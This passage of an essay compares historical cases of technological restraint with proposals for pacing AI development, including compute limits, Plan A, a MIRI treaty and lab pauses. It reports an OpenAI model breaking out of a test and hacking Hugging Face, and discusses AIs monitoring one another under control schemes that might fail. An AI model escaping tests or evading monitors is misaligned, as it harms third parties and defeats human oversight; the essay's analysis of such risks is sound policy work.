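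He Jiankui seems to have wanted to be first, so scientific rivalry helped cause the breach. Yet nobody is known to have followed him. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples, but Russia's health ministry considered it premature. When Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the rules of 106 countries in 2020, they found 75 that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and none that explicitly allowed it. Since 2015, the US Congress has used its yearly spending laws to stop regulators from considering applications to try it.

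An international summit in 2023 again called heritable human genome editing unacceptable for the time being. In May 2025, three organizations that represent researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. But commercial pressure was growing. The same year, American start-ups including Manhattan Genomics and Preventive announced research aimed at editing embryos safely enough to prevent disease.

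Waiting to edit embryos has done patients little harm so far, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would help the few who can't, such as two parents who both have cystic fibrosis, because all their embryos would inherit it. The restraint will be much harder to maintain if editing becomes safe and parents start to want it for common diseases or for other advantages.

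The norm held well by ordinary standards, with one known offender in more than a decade. The same record would be terrible for the delegates, because one unauthorized launch of their machine could kill everyone, while He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the clearest case of restraint that led to many deaths, because smoke from the fuels people burned instead kills many people. Communities and countries made these decisions separately. Local protests helped stop a planned plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine, and Italy soon closed its last reactors. Germany decided to phase out nuclear power rapidly after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, and shut its last three reactors in 2023. France kept building reactors for decades, and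 many countries never stopped.

According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, safety rules have made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. At first, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of new plants by a steady proportion, as usually happens with a new technology. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants being built and made it harder to try new designs, so engineers learned less about building them cheaply and safely. High costs then further discouraged construction.

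Fear was one reason American utilities cancelled many reactors, but some of this apparent restraint was a business decision. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than the utilities had expected, and high interest rates made such expensive projects harder to finance.

Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths for every terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution. Gas caused about 3, and nuclear power fewer than 0.1. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would cause around 200 deaths a year. Replacing it with gas would cause around 20, and replacing it with wind or solar power would cause very few.

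In a 2019 paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha compared Germany's electricity system after 2011 with a model of how it would have run had the closed reactors stayed open. They found that coal, gas and imports had filled most of the gap, and estimated that this caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels, which gives some idea of how many more deaths wider use might have prevented.

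AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the total loss from restraint at 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, along with $1 billion to $10 billion. The range is wide because nobody knows how many reactors countries would otherwise have built. Even the lower end is large compared with the harm from accidents. In 2005 a group of UN agencies estimated that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation, though estimates that cover all of Europe are several times higher. At 1,100 deaths a year, Germany's phase-out would cause 4,000 deaths in less than four years.

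Supporters of the phase-outs also worried about nuclear waste, the spread of nuclear weapons and accidents worse than any so far, which these figures don't include. Still, the voters and politicians who chose restraint mostly compared nuclear power with perfect safety instead of with coal. The delegates would make the same mistake if they ignored the people who will die of disease while the machine stays off.

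### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in one of two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins use left-handed amino acids, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop it. Most viruses and microbes that attack ordinary bacteria couldn't harm it either. It might then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water with little to limit it.

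In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists set out the dangers of mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*, alongside a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells. They thought making a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They also asked funders not to pay for such work. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because the body breaks these down slowly, which could make them useful as long-lasting drugs.

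Of the cases here, this one comes earliest in the life of its technology. No company sells mirror bacteria, no patient depends on them, and a state could hardly use one as a weapon without endangering its own people. Society would lose almost nothing at present by giving them up, and the disaster avoided might be enormous. Restraint is easiest to justify under these conditions. The delegates' choice is very different because it concerns a finished machine that could save millions of lives.

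The harder problem is how far short of a mirror bacterium to stop. In 2022 a Chinese laboratory led by Ting Zhu used a mirror enzyme to make the long RNA molecules found in ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. A complete mirror ribosome could make large quantities of useful drugs, but it would also be a major step towards a living mirror cell. Scientists discussed where to draw the line at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on mirror cells. Zhu and others argued that broad limits would block valuable work to prevent a remote danger. By 2026 there was wide agreement against making a mirror cell, but not on which earlier steps to restrict. If the restraint fails, it will probably be because each earlier step seemed harmless on its own.

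### Collections of cases

Six cases are too few to show how often restraint works, and people tend to choose such cases because they make good stories. Two collections are meant to address both problems.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if people could have gained a lot from a technology but held back for reasons other than direct harm to themselves, such as risks to strangers or ethical objections. A company that drops a product to avoid bankruptcy doesn't count. Researchers look for possible cases, choose promising ones and work out how much value people gave up and why.

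By October 2023 AI Impacts's project had investigated three cases, including nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts thinks that such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. It gives the loss as 100,000 to a million lives in its list but only "many thousands" in its summary of the lessons, so the estimate is very rough. The first Covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts attributes this to a lopsided incentive, since an ethics board that approves a trial gets the blame if a volunteer dies, but hardly anyone blames it when people die because a vaccine comes late.

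The third was geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. AI Impacts estimates that this could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century and cost a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and campaigners have discouraged even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown the method to be safe, though nobody can show this without experiments. After a prominent scientist broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. The delegates would create the same problem if their treaty banned safety research along with the launch, because nobody could then show that the launch was safe.

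AI Impacts itself doubts that these are all cases of resisted temptation. Society might gain trillions from geoengineering or earlier vaccines, but no single company or government would collect most of the money, so those that held back may not have been very tempted. Pfizer, for example, would not have earned much more by selling its vaccine a month sooner.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the researcher Matthijs Maas, has a wider scope, covering technologies that people delayed, dropped or never built, whatever their reasons. Maas has gathered about 160 candidates, many of which still need checking. They include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, a planned Soviet computer network, and a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. In another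 case, English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

Such a broad list can show how many things besides foresight stop a technology, but not how often people give one up because it is dangerous. Some entries are also doubtful. The essay lists a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, the story that Japanese historians reject. It also attributes the decline of early electric cars to the idea that petrol cars were more masculine, though a reader reasonably asked whether poor batteries might have mattered more.

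### What history can and can't show

Maas argues that we probably underestimate how common restraint is. People remember the dangerous weapons that were built and the treaties that failed. A weapon that was considered and rejected may be recorded only in an archive, if at all, and historians may assume that it would never have worked. This is a good reason to doubt that people always build whatever they can.

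We can't infer from 160 cases of restraint how likely restraint is to succeed, because nobody has counted the tempting technologies that people went ahead with. If there were 1,000 of them, 160 cases would be a fairly impressive record, but if there were 100,000, restraint would be very rare. Successful restraint is also hard to confirm. When people avoid an experiment and no disaster follows, they can't easily tell whether the experiment would have caused one.

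Ming officials stopped to control the budget, Japanese rulers to secure obedience, and utilities to avoid losing money. Only the biologists stopped mainly because they foresaw a new danger, and they did so early, when few people stood to gain much by continuing. These cases give the delegates little reason to expect people to hold back a finished and valuable machine for decades out of caution alone.

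Almost none of the cases was both worldwide and free of rivals. They could therefore make restraint look harder than it would be in a coordinated world, since scientists and governments sometimes held back even when others might overtake them. They could also make restraint look safer than it would be, because when one country gave up nuclear power, others kept building reactors and learning from them, so the world never lost the option. If Italy was wrong to give up nuclear power, France's experience could show that. A worldwide ban would leave no such comparison, so people would find it harder to notice a mistake.

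AI Impacts also points out that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so rules that prevent most plants from being built prevent most of the danger. A single powerful AI system, however, might endanger everyone, in which case restraint as successful as any described here would still not be enough.

### Short pauses and open-ended bans

The cases differ sharply in what was supposed to end them.

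| Case | Pressure from rivals | How long it held | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's guns | Little until 1853 | About two centuries, for new designs | Nobody said; foreign warships did |
| Ming voyages | None at sea | For good, after several reversals | Nobody said |
| Recombinant DNA | Competing laboratories | About seven months | A meeting to assess the dangers |
| Edited embryos | Some, and growing | Since 2015, with one known offender | Safety and broad agreement in society |
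| Nuclear power in Italy | Little | Since 1987 | A new political decision |
| Mirror bacteria | Very little so far | Since 2024 | Strong evidence of safety |

The recombinant DNA pause worked smoothly because its organizers told scientists when they would meet and what they had to decide. Scientists could return to work without anyone having to admit that the pause had been wrong, and nobody had time to build a career or a political movement around keeping the pause.

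When a ban has no end date, events determine when it is reviewed. Italy's government tried to bring back nuclear power, but Italians voted on the plan in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, and about 94 per cent rejected it. They might have rejected it anyway, but it was a very bad time to weigh the risks calmly. The Ming court reversed its policy whenever a different group gained power, until one group made further reversal impossible.

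A stated condition helps only if people can tell when they have met it. Researchers can measure how often an embryo edit goes wrong, but nobody has said how to measure broad agreement in society, or how many countries it would have to include. To get round this, Eric Lander and 17 other scientists and ethicists proposed in 2019 a worldwide moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, any country that wanted to allow a particular use would announce it publicly, discuss it with other countries for perhaps two years, and show that its own citizens broadly agreed. This gives each society a decision it can make, but it works only if the danger stays mostly within the country that takes the risk.

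Short pauses are not always better. The pause on recombinant DNA research could end quickly because the work proved fairly safe and precautions were easy to find. If mirror bacteria are as dangerous as the 38 scientists fear, a seven-month pause would achieve almost nothing, and a ban until there is strong evidence of safety would make more sense.

The delegates' machine combines the hardest features of both kinds. It may be too dangerous to launch just because a deadline has passed, and too valuable to leave off without regular reviews. The delegates could set a fixed date and a clear task, as the biologists did in 1975, but they shouldn't share the biologists' expectation that everyone would be back at work within the year.

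## Rules and proposals for setting the pace

The delegates' treaty needs a date, a task, and a rule for what anyone may do with the machine in the meantime. A fixed delay would keep it off until a set year. A speed limit would let people increase its power gradually. For differential progress, the delegates would move money and researchers into safety, so that protections are ready before the danger arrives. A conditional rule would allow each step only once there is evidence that it is safe.

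The table compares these rules using the delegates' earlier numbers: a 20 per cent risk today, which research normally cuts by 5 per cent a year.

| Rule | What inspectors must measure | If research goes to plan | If safety research stalls | If tests reveal only a fifth of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay of 40 years | Whether the machine is off | Launch at 2.7% risk | Launch at 20% | No change |
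| Speed limit, with full power after 40 years | How powerful the machine is | Full power at 2.7% | Full power at 20% | People may raise the power sooner than is safe |
| Differential progress, with research twice as fast and a launch after 23 years | Which research makes the machine safer | Launch at 2% | Launch at 20% | Money may go to research that doesn't help |
| Conditional rule, with a launch once tests show 2% | The risk itself | Launch at 2%, after 46 years | No launch | Launch at 10%, after 14 years |

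A fixed delay is the easiest rule to check, but it ends on time even if the wait achieved nothing. The conditional rule is the only one that keeps the machine off if research stalls. But weak tests damage it most, because the delegates would launch a machine five times as dangerous as they believed. They could guard against both failures by requiring a wait of at least forty years and a test result below 2 per cent. With weak tests, they would then launch at an actual risk of 2.7 per cent, and if research stalled, the machine would still stay off.

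### What inspectors can measure in AI

Nobody can yet measure the risk from superintelligence to within a few percentage points, so most proposals for pacing AI would limit something easier to measure. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares several such limits for American companies and suggests that they could work internationally with some changes.

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Inspectors would check what the chips were being used for. Companies could still prepare data for later training, and their engineers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models.

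A looser version combines a speed limit with differential progress. Companies would spend at least 70 per cent of their computing power on customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for making their models more capable. But much research improves both safety and capabilities. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish nearly everything they do with the safety share, so that any improvement to their models would help their competitors as much as themselves. The project still assumes that the safety share would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of direct work, so about half of all progress in capabilities would come from safety research. Having to publish could also make the research less useful, because companies might keep their newest methods out of it.

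Another speed limit would let companies do AI research only with models they had finished training at least nine months before. This would slow progress most when AI is improving fastest. A limit based on a fixed share of computing power would cause most of its delay earlier, when models are weaker and extra time is worth less.

Under the conditional version, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, limiting that chance to an average of about 1 per cent a month. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk every month, their combined risk would reach 40 per cent in 17 months. The group proposes such a high limit because it puts the risk at full speed at 75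 per cent and thinks the United States could do no better alone while staying ahead of China. Countries that coordinated would have no reason to accept that limit.

The AI Futures Project thought a conditional rule would be ideal if governments ran it well. By November, the group's own blog had published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, in which Westover (2026) argues against relying on one yet. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them for approval, so dangerous work might continue with official permission. Westover also compares the rule to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Because nobody can measure the risk while tests are this poor, a crude limit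 on computing power seems safer than a precise limit on risk.

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, uses all these kinds of rule at different stages. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan is meant to prevent a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research build better systems that do it even faster.

Astral Codex Ten explains how the deal works between two governments that expect each other to cheat. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side can inspect. They set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and set vast numbers of them to work on safety.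 In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, but the pause can continue for longer if the safety problem remains unsolved.

The economy still roughly doubles every year in the meantime, and according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. The rest live on a dividend from the proceeds of AI. Medicine would also advance quickly, which weakens the argument that a slowdown abandons the sick. AI below the dangerous level might save most of the people whom Bostrom wants to save by launching early.

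The plan keeps AI advancing because its authors think the amount of useful safety work matters more than the number of years that pass. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, doubts that human researchers could make superintelligence safe in a decade. He thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years. Safety work on early AI systems may also be useless for later ones, as in one version of Gan's model. And if no company risks falling behind, all of them can use safer designs that need more computing power, such as models that reason in words people can read.

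Another author roughly estimates the chance of a great future at 20 per cent with no slowdown, 50 per cent with ten years of blunt limits on computing power that make no exception for safety research, and 95 per cent with ten years of Plan A done well. Although both slowdowns last equally long, the gap between them is larger than the gap between blunt limits and no slowdown. These are one advocate's guesses, but he is right that lengthening a pause achieves nothing if nobody can do useful work during it.

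However, under the plan, people would learn how to trust AI systems partly by relying on AI systems they don't yet trust. These systems would be kept in guarded data centres, where AIs from different companies and countries would monitor one another and report anything suspicious to people. If these safeguards failed, a larger AI workforce would increase the danger instead of reducing it.

The deal could also collapse. One of the plan's authors sees about a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown would break down or badly decay within ten years. At that rate, a forty-year deal would have about a 6 per cent chance of lasting. A collapse could leave the world worse off, because the chips built in the meantime would make a new race faster. The plan would therefore have the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada, where they could be destroyed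 without a war on either country's soil. Even if governments adopt Plan A, Kokotajlo expects about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He and his colleagues put the chance that governments will adopt something like it at 5 to 20 per cent.

Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, objects that under Plan A officials would decide which research to allow and would limit computing power and robots for everyone. He thinks states have usually been more dangerous than companies, and that societies learn better by trial and error than by following a grand plan. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that each country would regulate its own companies, that the public could see the evidence, and that ten more years would leave more room for trial and error. It adds that an American president can already take control of an AI company. The point about trial and error is convincing,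 but the one about presidential power is less so, because under Plan A most Americans would also depend on their government for an income.

Others worry that monitoring hardware won't be enough. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects that researchers who can publish freely will eventually find a way to build superintelligence on hardware too modest for inspectors to monitor. The commenter would make it a serious crime to spread such knowledge. Kokotajlo replied that such a law would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader pointed out that if officials from both countries knew a secret method that needed few chips, either government could use it without the other finding out. Secrecy would therefore slow the method's spread without keeping the deal stable.

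### A halt without a date

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, proposed a stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would again lead. They would ban training runs that use more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, well below what the leading 2023 models needed, and move all but small groups of AI chips to monitored sites. People could keep using existing AI. The halt would last until development could continue without risking catastrophe.

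Inspectors can estimate the number of operations from the chips used and how long they run. But if better methods made training ten times as efficient, 10²⁴ operations would do what had once taken 10²⁵. The agreement would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. Enforcing this ban would require officials to judge ideas as well as count chips, and ideas are much easier to conceal than data centres. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would have been enough if governments had adopted it at once, but they say that AI progress could make it less effective and that the political will didn't exist.

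A strict halt differs from Plan A mainly in what people do with the time. It avoids relying on powerful AIs to do research, but also gives up their help. Someone who thinks such systems would probably deceive us should prefer the halt. The AI Futures Project includes such a halt in its scenario as "Plan S" and accepts that it might be the better plan. One reader suggested using the extra decades to make people more intelligent, so that they could solve the problem themselves. Kokotajlo thought it very unlikely that this would raise the intelligence of the whole population within sixty years.

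In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the blogger wolajacy argues that any pause would probably scare off investors and leave only the slow improvement of chips to advance AI. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks a very long stop is unlikely, because people won't forget about something so valuable. Chips would keep improving even on wolajacy's account, so a loss of investment alone is a better reason to expect a long delay than a permanent one.

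### Slowing the fastest years

MacAskill's case for slowing the intelligence explosion is about more than keeping AI under control. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the past century's technological changes happening in ten years, while people and institutions make decisions no faster than before. New weapons, claims to resources in space, and AI systems that might deserve rights could all require decisions at about the same time.

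Suppose AI produced a century of progress in a single year. A law that took two years to pass would take effect after 200 years' worth of change. If people stretched that century over ten years, the law would take effect after 20 years' worth. The slowdown would postpone everything afterwards by only nine years, which is almost nothing compared with the long future MacAskill has in mind. But the delay would be a large loss for people now alive. About 560 million people would die in nine years at today's rate, although progress ten times as fast as the last century's would save many of them.

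AI might also help people decide faster. Kokotajlo expects society to change at a speed between that of human thought and that of the AI advisers people consult. Faster decisions would shorten the slowdown people need, but legislatures would still have to debate and voters would still have to be persuaded.

A slowdown of this kind has to come at the right moment. Time is most valuable when AI can help with safety and is about to become dangerous, which is also why Bostrom would pause briefly just before launch. But people may not recognize that moment until it has passed, since AI could make nine months of normal progress in days. A speed limit that governments had agreed on in advance would take effect as soon as progress exceeded it, without anyone having to declare an emergency.

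### A letter that asks for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, many employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back work with other countries on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated AI development advances. They wanted these tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

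The letter had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. In an early count, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of those at Google and its AI company, DeepMind. The letter is strong evidence that senior people in the industry fear the speed of their own work, but weaker evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

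Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide ban, complained that the letter played down the danger. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was 2 per cent or 90 per cent. He also doubted that the "security measures" mentioned in the letter could restrain a superintelligence. A blunter letter would probably have attracted fewer signatures, and this one was partly meant to show that people who disagree about the danger can agree to prepare.

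It achieved that agreement partly by leaving out the rule. Leicht (2026) observes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents can attack plans its supporters don't have, while supporters promise benefits it might not bring. In a September letter, state lawmakers asked the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions to slow down.

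### Pausing alone

OpenAI had already made one of those occasional decisions. In July, one of its models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay, which was meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely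 more than a few months apart.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but the effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic may therefore lose a good part of its lead while hardly changing when dangerous capabilities arrive.

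Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. The estimates below show how much such waits would delay three milestones if companies always observed them. The first two columns come from Lifland, and the last from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

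| Wait | AI does all AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The 14-day wait has a modest effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

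A shared pause could delay dangerous AI much longer than a pause by one company. Suppose three companies would reach a dangerous level of AI in 12, 13 and 14 months. If only the leader stops all work for a year, the second company still reaches that level in month 13, a delay of one month. If all three stop for a year, none reaches it until month 24. The estimate of two to three days is an even poorer guide to the effect of a shared pause, because it describes a company that postponed one stage of its work and carried on with the rest. It also leaves out any effects besides the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers to safety, which could matter more than the delay itself.

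One company's successful pause would not show that a shared pause would go well. A company can define its own pause, change the terms and restart without asking anyone. In a shared pause, governments would have to agree on a definition, detect cheating and decide together when to resume.

A lone pause could still help bring about a shared one. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if the others don't follow. This plan limits what the company can lose. But the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and Irving points out that companies seldom act on such evidence.
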